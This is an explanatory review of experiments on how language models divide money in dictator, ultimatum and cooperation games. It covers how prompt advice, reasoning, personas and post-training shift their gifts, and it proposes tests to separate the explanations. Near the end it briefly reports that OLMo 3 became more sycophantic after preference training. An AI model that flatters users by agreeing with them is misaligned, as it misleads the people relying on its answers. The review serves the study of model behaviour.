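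GPT-4, GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game. A player who wanted money would do the opposite, because the recipient can refuse a low offer only in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish between games with and without a possible refusal.

Another possible explanation is that the ultimatum prompt contains five sentences of advice, including the argument that a sensible responder will accept any positive amount, while the dictator prompt contains only two. A model that follows advice would therefore offer less in the ultimatum game, which could easily explain Kimi's drop from 35% to 5%. The dictator prompt also calls the model a "proposer" and in one place calls the recipient the "responder," which may have made it harder for the models to tell the two games apart.

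### What the advice adds

The advice adds no information, because the rules already make it clear that giving less leaves more to keep. If it changes a model's gift, it must either draw attention to the payoff or lead the model to take "should" as a hint about what the user wants. In the second case, giving nothing reflects obedience rather than selfishness.

Polachek and colleagues didn't run the dictator game without the advice, so we can only estimate its effect by comparing their results with other studies. The advice seems to have made almost no difference to GPT-4, which gave 49% with it and 50% in Mei and colleagues' experiment, or to GPT-4o, which gave 46% with it and 50% in Li and Shirado's. GPT-3.5 gave 15% with the advice, compared with 35% in Mei and colleagues' experiment, and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing, compared with 28% in Li and Shirado's.

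These comparisons are rough because the prompts also differ in currency, wording and the request to act human. GPT-3.5's gifts in particular change a good deal when the prompt changes slightly. R1's drop is harder to dismiss because its gifts varied little within each study.

The advice may have had an even larger effect on Claude Opus 4.5, if that is the model labeled Opus 4.1. In Affonso's ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, Opus 4.5 still cooperated 56% of the time in the last round. Cooperating in the last round is a bit like giving in a dictator game, since it costs the player something and the other player can no longer return the favor or retaliate. Yet the same model gave only 3% as a dictator under Polachek and colleagues' instructions. The advice is an obvious possible explanation, although nine earlier rounds with the same partner could also make a model more cooperative.

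The ultimatum results show that some models can easily move back. In a second version of that prompt, Polachek and colleagues repeated the request to respond as a human just before the final instruction. The repetition raised Kimi's offers by about 30 percentage points, Opus's by 21, GPT-4's by 15 and R1's by 8, but lowered Sonnet's by 7. The same request was already at the top of the prompt, so its position mattered a lot. For these models, the prompt seems to work more as a set of competing hints than as a description of a game.

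R1's written reasoning fits that description. Polachek and colleagues reproduce two examples from the ultimatum game with 20 rupees, both ending with an offer of 5. In one, R1 wrote that "the experiment is nudging me towards offering 1," but also that the user wanted a human response. It wrote that perhaps "the user wants to see if I understand the game theory solution," and switched between 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees.

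In the ultimatum game, the most common reason R1 gave for offering more than 1 rupee was that people reject low offers. In the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer, R1 gave nothing. Its more generous ultimatum offers may therefore have come mostly from caution. However, R1's written reasoning may not show what determined its answer, and the paper includes no examples of that reasoning from the dictator game.

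### Evidence that reasoning doesn't always make models selfish

Polachek and colleagues describe R1 as the only one of the ten models that reasons before it answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 also do this by default, without showing the full text. Gemini gave 22% and GPT-5 gave 34%. Opus, whose extended reasoning is off unless a user turns it on, gave only 3%. So a model can give very little without reasoning, and reasoning doesn't always lead a model to give nothing, even when the prompt recommends giving nothing.

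Tak and colleagues compared several models with thinking switched on and off, including in a dictator game with pots of $5 to $15. They report how sadness changed giving. They induced it by describing the feeling in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity directly. Both methods made models give more when thinking was on, as sadness has done in some experiments with people. The effects were weaker and less consistent with thinking off.

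The paper doesn't report how much the models gave in a neutral state, so the experiment can't confirm or contradict Li and Shirado's main result. But it shows that reasoning can amplify an influence toward generosity. Reasoning may also have amplified the effect of the payoff advice on R1, in that case toward giving less. If so, reasoning makes a model more sensitive to whatever the prompt emphasizes, and it lowers giving in ordinary dictator games because a typical description of the game emphasizes points and payoffs.

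Results from games of cooperation are mixed too. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models repeatedly chose how much to contribute to a shared pot and whether to join a group that could punish free riders. The reasoning models took advantage of the others' contributions much more often than the ordinary models, which almost never did. But in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Thinking version cooperated at similar rates, 28.5% and 26.5%.

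The newest models in that study also played the last round very differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Its explanations mentioned trust and reputation in the early rounds, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect." Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, and its explanations mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Both models wrote out reasons for their choices, so writing out reasons doesn't by itself make a model choose selfishly.

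Reasoning could still make a model's behavior more consistent, which matters when deciding whether to call that behavior a trained disposition. Dong and colleagues described each of seven tasks in different ways and found that R1 was, on average, more consistent across the descriptions than the other models they tested.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that ordinary models give half by default, perhaps because it is the most obvious amount. A reasoning model writes a few hundred words before it answers, so it can consider other amounts and may choose one of them instead.

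Qwen fits this explanation well. It gave exactly half in all 100 games with thinking off and usually nothing with thinking on. o1 fits less well, because it thought for about 26 seconds on average, compared with under 2 for GPT-4o, and still gave half in about 84% of games. Maybe o1 also chooses half on reflection. The explanation is also incomplete, because a model that no longer gives half by default could just as well give 70%, yet the new answer is nearly always lower than half.

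Li and Shirado suggest that ordinary models are generous because human raters reward helpful and cooperative answers, and that reasoning models become greedy because their methods come from competitive settings, such as programs that beat people at poker. The part about poker seems far-fetched, because developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming problems, where a right answer doesn't come at anyone's expense.

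A more modest version of the idea is that this training teaches a model to look for a quantity to maximize. In a dictator game, the obvious candidate is the number of points it keeps. Tak and colleagues found a similar pattern with lotteries: models with thinking on tended to choose the option with the highest expected payoff, even without being told to maximize anything.

Decent evidence suggests that this isn't the full explanation. R1 and Claude kept giving about 30% in Li and Shirado's game, losing 30 points and gaining nothing in return. Tak and colleagues also asked models to price small items such as mugs and notebooks. With thinking on, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 would sell them for $5.17 on average but pay up to $7.89 for them, so a trader could keep buying items from it and selling them back at a profit. Tak and colleagues suspect that post-training for helpfulness makes the model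 set prices that seem fair to the other side.

Reasoning can also reduce cooperation in models that weren't specially trained to reason. Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o, one such model, to write out a fixed number of steps before choosing in the shared-pot game. It contributed in 96% of games without the steps and in 33% with 15 steps. In one example with five steps, the last was to account for uncertainty and maximize self-interest, although the prompt hadn't asked for that. Contributions also fell by more than half when they showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect and answer again. Qwen always gave half with its thinking off, although it had the same training as with its thinking on. Training could still affect what a reasoning model writes in its steps.

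The third possibility is that a reasoning model recognizes the game as a textbook problem and looks for the expected solution. The best evidence for this is that R1 speculated about whether the user wanted the game theory solution. In both examples, it also named the ultimatum game and recalled how much people usually offer.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found a related effect in the words a model used. Researchers made the model more or less altruistic by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 0.2 times per answer without this change, 1.5 times when they made the model less altruistic and 0.02 times when they made it more altruistic. Economics vocabulary and small gifts therefore go together, at least in that model. This doesn't show that treating the game as an economics problem caused the small gifts, because the added pattern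 could have changed both.

The textbook explanation is also hard to refute, because R1's answers with and without the payoff advice could both come from memory. R1 gave almost nothing with the advice, which is the selfish solution, and about the human average without it.

### How to tell them apart

The existing results can't distinguish between the three explanations because all of them predict that reasoning lowers giving in a standard dictator game. A better experiment would change the game so that the explanations predict different results. It should compare one model, such as Qwen3-30B, with reasoning on and off, so that training stays the same.

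One useful change is to tell the model that the recipient earned the money, since people in List's experiment tended to leave earned money alone. If reasoning only replaces a default answer with a considered one, a model that gives half without reasoning should give more than half when it reasons, because the recipient earned the money. A model that maximizes its own points would still keep them.

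Another approach is to describe the same choice as an everyday situation. For example, a shop picks one of two customers at random, hands that customer $100, and asks how much they would like to give the other. The payoffs are the same as in the laboratory and the two people are still strangers, but there is no mention of a game, a player or an experiment.

| Version of the game | Reasoning replaces a default answer | Reasoning leads to maximizing one's own payoff | Reasoning leads to a textbook answer |
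|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dictator game | gift falls | gift falls | gift falls |
| The recipient earned the money | gift rises above half | gift falls | gift falls |
| Everyday story with the same payoffs | gift falls | gift falls | little change |

All three explanations could be partly right, and different ones could apply to different models, so the size of any change would matter as well as its direction. For example, if the everyday story reduced Qwen's drop from 40 points to 20, recognizing a textbook problem would plausibly explain about half of the drop.

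Each version should also run with and without the two sentences of payoff advice. Existing comparisons suggest that the advice lowers R1's gift by about 28 points and GPT-4o's by about 3, but the two models were trained differently. Testing a single model with reasoning on and off would show how much reasoning adds to the advice's effect. Another version could recommend giving everything away. If reasoning mainly makes a model follow hints more closely, that advice should raise its gifts about as much as the original advice lowers them.

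## Persona instructions: acting selfish, generous or like a particular person

A persona instruction guides a model's decision more directly than the payoff advice Polachek and colleagues used, because it tells the model what kind of person to be. Even GPT-3.5 adjusts its gifts to match the persona when the description makes clear how generous that person is. Descriptions that give only someone's age, job and personality type have mostly small effects, which differ from model to model.

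### Philanthropists and ruthless traders

Phelps and Russell (2025) wrote 15 role prompts for GPT-3.5 in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, three in each of five groups. The altruistic roles were a "selfless philanthropist," a compassionate social worker and a devoted environmentalist. The selfish roles included a shrewd businessperson, the competitive roles included a "ruthless equities trader," and the cooperative roles included a diplomatic negotiator. The control prompts assigned no particular character. One began "You are a participant in a psychology experiment," another began "You are a helpful assistant," and the third gave no role.

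The researchers combined each role with 30 random sets of details that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters, the recipient's pronoun and the labels of the options. They ran every combination three times at two temperatures on three versions of GPT-3.5, for up to 1,620 answers per group. The dictator could choose among five amounts and usually gave either nothing or half, which was $2.

| Role group | Average gift | Gave nothing | Gave half | Gave everything |
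|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 21% | 69% | 9% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 25% | 73% | 1% |
| Control | 18% | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| Selfish | 5% | 93% | 5% | 3% |
| Competitive | 3% | 96% | 3% | 2% |

The averages come from the paper. The other columns are estimates that assume every gift was nothing, half or everything. If *m* is the average gift, *s* its standard deviation and *h* the share of equal splits, then

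*h* = 4 × (*m* − *m*² − *s*²)

For the altruistic group, *m* is 0.44 and *s* is 0.27, so *h* is about 0.69.

The roles mostly changed how often GPT-3.5 gave half instead of nothing. Even in the altruistic roles, it rarely gave everything, and it gave nothing about a fifth of the time. It gave six points more in the altruistic roles than in the cooperative ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in any of the three versions of the model. One reason may be that some altruistic roles don't call for giving money to this recipient; a devoted environmentalist, for example, could do more for the planet by keeping it.

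The control group's 18% is low for GPT-3.5, which gave 35% in Mei and colleagues' experiment and tended to give half in Brookins and DeBacker's. The likely reason is the wording of the instructions, which Phelps and Russell print in an earlier version of the paper. The instructions call the recipient an "investment partner" and add, "The object is to earn money for yourself." GPT-3.5 gave 15% with Polachek and colleagues' prompt, which included similar advice about payoffs.

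Phelps and Russell kept this sentence in all five groups so that only the role would differ. That makes the comparison between roles fair, but it also makes 18% a poor estimate of what GPT-3.5 usually gives. The same instructions ask for decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier," even in the control version that doesn't outline one. (The control group also lost about 9% of its answers to refusals and invalid choices, compared with at most about 2% in the other groups.)

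### A role and a default

A model's default is how it behaves when the prompt doesn't describe a character, and a role is a character the prompt asks it to play. A model that gives nothing when playing a ruthless trader may give half the money by default.

A model's average gift without a role measures its default, and the difference between its gifts in a generous role and a selfish one measures how much instructions can change its giving. In Phelps and Russell's experiment, the default is 18% and the difference is 41 points (44% minus 3%). Another model could have the same difference but give half by default, or have the same default and hardly respond to roles.

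GPT-3.5 gave very different amounts in different roles, which shows that it can turn a word like "selfless" or "ruthless" into a suitable gift even though the role descriptions don't mention the payoffs. This is evidence that the model understands and follows the descriptions, but not that it is generous or selfish itself, since the same model produced both results.

Phelps and Russell go further and argue that a model has no character of its own, only the characters that different prompts call up, which they name simulacra. They say the familiar helpful assistant typically comes from hidden text at the start of a conversation. Their view seems too strong, because the control prompts also produced a characteristic pattern of gifts, and Einwiller and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 kept splitting equally when the system prompt was short or empty. These regularities may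 not amount to a character, but researchers can measure them.

How GPT-3.5 behaves without a role depends on the game, however, so a single game can give a misleading idea of it. Phelps and Russell also had GPT-3.5 play six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The control group cooperated 56% of the time, close to the 62% for the cooperative roles and well above the 41% for the selfish ones. In the dictator game, the control group was closer to the selfish roles.

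An early experiment by Horton shows another difficulty. Horton told several GPT-3 models to care only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about their own payoff, then had them choose between two fixed divisions of money. In an example that Phelps and Russell give, the dictator can take 600 and leave the recipient 300, or take 500 and leave 700. A selfish dictator should choose the first division. The second is better for both the total (1,200 instead of 900) and fairness (a gap of 200 instead of 300).

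According to *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), the most capable model, text-davinci-003, followed all three instructions. With no instruction, it consistently chose the division with the larger total, so telling it to maximize the total was a weak test. It would have made the same choice if it had ignored the instruction. The selfish instruction was a better test because following it meant making a different choice.

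The less capable GPT-3 models didn't adjust their choices to the instructions. As with the three smaller models in Johnson and Obradovich's experiment, this is little evidence of how generous they are.

### Ten thousand random people

Researchers who want to simulate a population need characters more ordinary than philanthropists or ruthless traders. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) tried to create them by giving models random profiles. The study was revised several times, most recently in November 2025, and a journal published it in March 2026.

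Ma tested ten models from five families, with 10,000 trials each. Every trial began with a new profile of nine demographic facts, including age, gender, education, income and occupation, and one of 16 personality types. The types come from the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that classifies people by four either-or traits, such as introversion or extraversion. The temperature also varied randomly between 0 and 1.

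In the game, both players start with the same amount, between $10 and $100, and the dictator receives an additional sum to divide. The recipient is a friend, a stranger the dictator will meet afterward, or a stranger the dictator will have no further contact with. In the "give" version, the dictator can transfer anything from nothing to the whole additional sum. In the "take" version, the dictator can also take some of the recipient's money.

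### What the arithmetic check left out

The models also had to work out how much money each player would end up with. Ma kept only the trials with correct amounts, because a model that gets them wrong may not understand what it is choosing. Llama 3.1 70B got the amounts right 96% of the time, and Qwen2.5 7B only 5%.

Comparing these two models is therefore risky, because the trials that pass the check may not be typical. Suppose a model gives nothing in half of its trials and half of the money in the rest, so its average gift is 25%. The sums are easier when no money changes hands, so the model gets them right in 8% of the trials where it gives nothing but only 2% of the others. The check then keeps 5% of all trials, and four fifths of those are gifts of nothing. The average gift falls to 10%, although the model's behavior is the same.

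The possible error is easy to calculate for the give version. If the check keeps a share *k* of the trials, and the average gift in those is *m*, then the average over all trials is somewhere between

*km* and *km* + (1 − *k*)

The lower limit assumes that the model gave nothing in every discarded trial, and the upper limit assumes that it gave everything. The limits are 1 − *k* apart. If the check removed the same share of trials in both versions, this gap is about 4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 95 points for Qwen2.5 7B. The real error is probably much smaller than 95 points, but we can't tell from the surviving trials how much smaller.

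Throwing away trials also makes it harder to detect real effects. If gifts vary equally in both cases, an estimate from 535 trials has a standard error more than four times as large as one from 9,633. A model that often fails at arithmetic can therefore seem unaffected by its persona because few of its answers remain.

### How to read one of Ma's coefficients

For each model, Ma used a regression to estimate how every part of the profile and the situation affected the gift. In simplified form, the regression fits this formula to the data:

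giving rate = *a* + *b*₁ × friend + *b*₂ × meets later + *b*₃ × woman + …

Each named variable is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't, and *b*₁, *b*₂, etc. are the coefficients. If *b*₂ is 0.05, a dictator who will meet the recipient afterward gives 5 percentage points more, on average, than one who won't, when everything else in the formula is equal. With $60 to divide, that is $3.

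The average gift can rise by $3 because a few answers change a lot, even if the model never raises a gift by exactly $3. If it gives only nothing or half, a coefficient of 0.05 means that one answer in ten changed from nothing to half, because 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The charts in Ma's earlier working paper suggest that the demographic effects are small. Their scale extends to only about 2 percentage points for the effect of being a woman, compared with about 10 points for being a friend of the recipient and about −50 points for having the option to take.

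### How closely the models followed human patterns

Ma then checked whether each coefficient had the same sign as in experiments with people. The published score covers 14 factors, but a model can match people on only 12 of them, because human studies disagree about household income and people don't have a temperature setting.

| Model | Trials kept out of 10,000 | Factors that matched people, out of 12 |
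|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,997 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9,633 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,020 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 8,271 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4,582 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,442 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 535 | 1 |
| Phi-3 14B | 2,980 | 6 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 773 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 9,561 | 2 |

In the Llama and Gemma families, where the small models had more than 4,000 usable trials, larger models do not consistently match people better. Llama 3.1 8B matched people on one more factor than the 70B version. Larger models seem to do better in the Qwen and Phi families, but the two small models there have very few usable trials, so many of their effects may have been too uncertain to count.

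The amounts the models gave showed no steady trend with model size either. Most models' gifts clustered at zero and half, and Llama 3.1 70B, the middle size in its family, had the most continuous spread. People's gifts also peak at zero and half, but about 47% of the human dictators in Engel's data gave some other amount.

Ma's distributions include the take version of the game, so a transfer of zero is not always the most selfish choice available. It is in the give version, but a dictator who transfers zero in the take version could have taken the recipient's money and didn't.

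GPT-4o matched people on only two factors, both about the situation. It gave more to a stranger it would meet later and less when it could also take from the other player. None of the demographic facts or personality types that Ma scored had a significant effect on how much it gave. GPT-4o had 9,561 usable trials, so a small sample can't explain why it matched people on so few factors.

As a group, the models also responded more to the situation than to their profiles. The next table sorts the 12 factors into three kinds, with four factors in each. Each row covers 40 results because there are ten models and four factors.

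| Kind of factor | Same direction as people | No significant effect | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics (age, education, gender, marriage) | 11 | 26 | 3 |
| Personality (the four Myers–Briggs traits) | 21 | 18 | 1 |
| Situation (friendship, later meeting, option to take, stake) | 26 | 11 | 3 |

Ma concludes that giving a model a human identity isn't enough to make it behave like a human. This is fair for the demographic facts, whose effects matched human patterns in only about a quarter of cases. But the conclusion is too broad for Llama 3.1 405B and a 70-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which each matched people on 10 of the 12 factors.

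The human patterns are also an imperfect standard. Ma notes that most of the research comes from Western, educated and fairly rich populations. Studies of generosity usually measure personality with the Big Five rather than the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, so the expected effects of the Myers–Briggs types depend on how closely the two correspond.

A profile like this gives little instruction about generosity. Someone told to play a 43-year-old married woman who works in manufacturing has no obvious reason to change a gift, and developers may not want a model to treat women as more generous than men. Ma suggests that training to remove stereotypes could explain why GPT-4o ignored its profiles. GPT-4o's result is therefore weak evidence about its ability to play a role, though it is decent evidence that an ordinary description of a person doesn't change how much it gives by default.

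The personality types are closer to instructions about character. Assigning the "feeling" type instead of the "thinking" type, for example, made five of the ten models more generous. A model could produce this result by associating the word "feeling" with kindness, without having learned anything more about how such a person decides.

Ma also asked the models to predict what a person with a given profile would do, instead of playing that person. The results were broadly similar, although GPT-4o matched people on four factors instead of two. Playing a person and predicting one may be much the same task for these models, so errors in predicting people could carry over into how they play a human role.

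### What GPT-4 expects people to give

Capraro and colleagues found this kind of mistake in GPT-4 and GPT-4o and call it an "optimistic bias." Their February 2024 draft, *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gives the details for GPT-4. They gave the model 108 sets of instructions, 94 of them for the standard dictator game, from experiments in 12 countries. For each set, they asked how 1,000 people living in the country where the experiment took place would choose.

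| | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Gave nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Gave half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Gave everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

The averages cover all 94 standard games, and the other rows cover the 41 experiments with full distributions. GPT-4 predicted too high an average in 74 of the 94 games, mainly because it predicted that far too many people would give everything away. The extra 13 people in every 100 add 13 points to the predicted average, which is more than the gap of about 12 points between the predicted and actual averages. GPT-4 also predicted too few equal splits, which lowers its average by about 5 points.

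(The share of equal splits may be too low. In the draft's own worked example, GPT-4 expects 350 of 1,000 people to split equally, but the researchers list the share as 0.05 instead of 0.35. This could be just a misprint.)

GPT-4 also overestimated people's generosity in other versions of the game. When dictators could also take money, they took 17% of the endowment on average, while GPT-4 predicted that they would give 18%. In another set of experiments, dictators could only transfer everything or nothing, and the researchers varied the verb that described the choice. With the verb "boost," 5% of people chose the generous option, compared with 29% when the selfish option was to "steal." GPT-4 correctly predicted more generosity with "steal," but its estimates of 37% for "boost" and 55% for "steal" were far too high.

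The cause of this bias is unclear. It could be GPT-4's training text, or post-training on human ratings, which Capraro and colleagues think may have encouraged a flattering view of people.

### Why "answer as a human" may not be enough

If a model's estimate of what people give on average is too high, such as 42%, it can follow an instruction to act like a person and still give more than people do. This may partly explain why asking for human-like decisions generally raised the models' offers in Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum game. Similarly, in Brookins and DeBacker's prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated much more often than people, even though its prompt included an instruction to pretend to be human.

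But GPT-4's optimistic predictions about people don't explain all of its giving. If its gifts had matched those predictions, it would have averaged about 42% and given nothing in about a fifth of games. When Polachek and colleagues asked it to respond as a human, it gave an average of 49% as dictator, about the same as it gave in Mei and colleagues' experiment without that request. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4, but the comparison suggests that the request didn't change its giving much.

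Asking a model to act like "a human" also leaves open which human, so even a model with perfect knowledge of people would have to choose. If it chose the most common kind of person, it would always give nothing, and if it aimed for the average, it would give 28% every time. Neither choice would reproduce the spread of human gifts, and the model isn't instructed to be a different person in each call.

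An experiment could separate mistaken beliefs about people from a persistent default by asking one model three questions about each of Capraro and colleagues' sets of instructions: what it would give, what it would give as a typical person in that country, and what people there give on average. If the second answer follows the third from one set to the next, the model is playing the role but its estimate of what people give is wrong. If the second answer stays close to the first even where the model predicts that people behave differently, the default persists despite the role. The games with different verbs would be especially useful, because GPT-4 predicts that changing "boost" to "steal" raises the share of generous choices by 18 percentage points.

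## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

Capraro and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4's optimistic predictions about people came from its training text or from post-training. It is also unclear which of these explains why GPT-4 often gives half. The obvious test is to have a base model and the chat model built from it play the same dictator game. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their main chatbots, so the test has to use open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma, whose developers often publish both versions.

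There doesn't seem to be a published dictator-game experiment comparing base models with their post-trained versions, so it is still unclear how much of chat models' generosity comes from post-training. The existing evidence is indirect, and some of it suggests that post-training makes models less generous.

### Measuring giving in a model that only continues text

A base model may not answer a direct question, so a researcher can write a document that stops just before the amount given. The document could describe an experiment in which each participant received $10 and could give any part of it to a stranger, and end with "Participant 12 gave the stranger $".

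The researcher can then read off the model's probability for each amount without drawing any samples. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

| Continuation | Probability | Share of all amounts |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.27 | 30% |
| $1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| $2 | 0.06 | 7% |
| $3 | 0.18 | 20% |
| $5 | 0.27 | 30% |
| $10 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Anything else | 0.10 | – |

The amounts have a total probability of 0.90, so the mean gift is

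(0.03 × 1 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.18 × 3 + 0.27 × 5 + 0.09 × 10) / 0.90 = 3.27

The giving rate is about 33%, with 30% equal splits and 30% zeros. The temperature setting doesn't matter here, because nobody draws a token.

An amount can take more than one token. If the model writes numbers digit by digit, a "1" could be the whole gift or the start of "10". Here "1" has a probability of 0.12, and a "0" follows it three quarters of the time, so $10 has a probability of 0.09. Someone who looked only at the first token would wrongly record all 0.12 as gifts of $1.

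The leftover 10% matters little in this example, because the mean would stay between 29% and 39% even if all of it stood for gifts of nothing or all of it for gifts of everything. But the leftover can be far larger. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used this method to study how well models predict people's choices. When they ended each prompt with an unfinished data field for the decision, the possible answers received about 90% of the probability. With looser endings, the possible answers received less than 10%. They excluded any pair of models in which either one gave the possible answers less than 80% of the probability on average.

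### How the prompt can create a difference

Rewriting the game as text to complete also changes the task. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* uses a chat prompt that gives the model the role of decision maker and requires only a whole number as the answer. A chat model responds to this prompt by making its own choice, while a model completing the sentence about Participant 12 has to guess somebody else's.

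The same model can give quite different answers when it chooses how much to give and when it predicts how much people would give. GPT-4 predicted that people would give about 42% on average, but it gave about 50% itself. If a base model gave 42% when filling in the choice of "Participant 12" and its chat version gave 50% when addressed as "you", the gap might be due entirely to the prompts and not to post-training.

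Chat models are also trained with special markers around each turn of a conversation, which are rare or absent in base models' training data. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested how well both versions predicted people's choices with and without the markers. Base models won 5.0 comparisons for every one they lost when both versions were given plain text, and 5.3 when both were given the chat format, so the format doesn't explain the main result. However, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that chat models predicted people's responses worse with their own chat markers than without them, especially in the Qwen3 family.

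Another problem, which no choice of prompt can fix, is that the same training examples can teach a model both how to answer and what to prefer. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) always starts with SFT because a model has to learn to reply with an option number before it can be tested. To limit the effect on preferences, the paper uses balanced examples in the early stages, which in most cases leave the model with no strong preference, and varies the content only in the last stage. Nobody can do this with a chat model that a company has already trained.

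### Experiments with neighboring games

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans come closest to a before-and-after dictator experiment in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely when they earn a reward, to maximize a model's payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it also behaved more selfishly on tests outside its training, including the dictator game.

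This experiment shows that training on one game can change how much a model gives in another, although it doesn't compare a base model with a chat model, and the reward was for winning points rather than for pleasing users. OpenAI reports a similar effect in the other direction, where reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits improved behavior well outside the areas used in training. A chat model could therefore learn to split money equally even if no one ever rewarded it for doing so in a dictator game.

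*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions in seven games, but not in the dictator game. The most similar is a donation game in which three players start each round with 2 points, and each can give up points to benefit the other two. In one version, when a player gives up 0.6 points, each of the others receives 0.6. Copies of one model played each other for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 earlier rounds.

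The table shows how often each model donated, averaged over the payoffs. The last column covers models trained further after SFT, either on preferences between answers or on rewards.

| Family | Base | After SFT | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeekMath | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 (from Llama 3.1) | 89% | 14% | 6% |
| Zephyr (from Mistral) | 48% | 27% | 15% |
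| InternLM2 | 42% | 31% | 35% |
| OLMo 3 | 2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade (from Qwen3) | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Average | 54% | 14% | 10% |

Average donations fall from 54% to 10%, but this may not show that post-training makes models less generous, because the base models seem to have responded little to the payoffs. Those in the first three rows cooperated nearly all the time in almost every game, whatever it cost them. SmolLM2's base model also made nearly the lowest possible claim in a game where players name an amount of money. A model that always picked the first option listed would produce this pattern if the cooperative option and the lowest claim came first. InternLM2's base model also varied little with the payoffs, cooperating about 35–45% of the time in all five games where the players have the same choices.

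Liu and colleagues' sampling settings also exaggerate such habits. They used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. With these settings, a model that favors one of two options by 73% to 27% picks it every time.

The base models of OLMo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade responded to the payoffs. OLMo's almost never donated, but it joined a shared project 96% of the time when joining paid off as long as enough others joined. Its rate of volunteering fell from 83% to 30% as volunteering became more expensive. So of all the base models' donations, these two models' are the most worth interpreting, and post-training changed the donation rate by less than five percentage points in both families.

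Showing models 40 earlier rounds instead of two lowered cooperation across six games by only about 1 point in base models, but by about 8 points after SFT and 11 after further training. A dictator game has no earlier rounds, so single decisions are a better guide to it. Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation in single decisions, averaged over five games, was 55% in the base model, 40% after SFT, 56% after reinforcement learning on human preferences, 67% after a stage that rewarded following instructions precisely and 62% after the final three stages. One stage can apparently undo another's effect, so comparing only the first and last versions could miss most of the changes.

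Other work on published checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training) suggests that different tendencies appear at different stages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after direct preference optimization, a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the same model family, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that neither this stage nor the reinforcement learning after it had a systematic effect on choices between risky prospects. It is unknown whether giving follows the pattern of sycophantic agreement or that of risky choices, but OLMo 3's checkpoints are free to download and testing this would be inexpensive.

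### Which version predicts people better

Shapira and colleagues ran the largest comparison of base and post-trained models in strategic games. They tested 120 pairs from 23 model families on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. Rather than have the models play, the researchers gave each model the game up to the point where a person had to choose, then compared the probabilities it assigned with what the person did.

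The model whose predictions had the higher correlation with choices won each comparison. After excluding pairs that answered unreliably or predicted poorly, the researchers had 235 comparisons. Base models won 213 of them and post-trained models won 22.

In one-shot games the result reversed. In a test using 2,416 games with two players and two options each, and about 93,000 human decisions, post-trained models won 57 comparisons and base models won 14. The same reversal occurred within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4.

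Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves a model from what people do toward what people approve of. The model then matches people's behavior better when they follow the norm, but worse when they bluff, retaliate or hold grudges, which they can do only in games with more than one round.

The study contains no dictator game, and it measures how well models predict people's choices, not how much the models give. The chat version might predict dictator games better, since they are one-shot games, but a model that predicts selfish people perfectly could still give half itself.

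Predictions can also correlate highly with human giving and still be far off on average. A model that overestimated giving by 20 points in every version of a dictator game would have a correlation of 1, because it would still predict the differences between versions correctly. GPT-4's overestimates of human generosity are partly of this kind.

A more basic difficulty is that "the norm" is ambiguous. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. But Shapira and colleagues also describe the norm as the cooperative and fair behavior that human raters like. In the dictator game, the equilibrium for players who care only about money is to give nothing, while the fair division is half. Their account therefore gives no clear prediction for this game without specifying which norm post-training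 favors. Ordinary chat models split the money equally, which suggests that it favors fairness, but many reasoning models give somewhat less, closer to the equilibrium.

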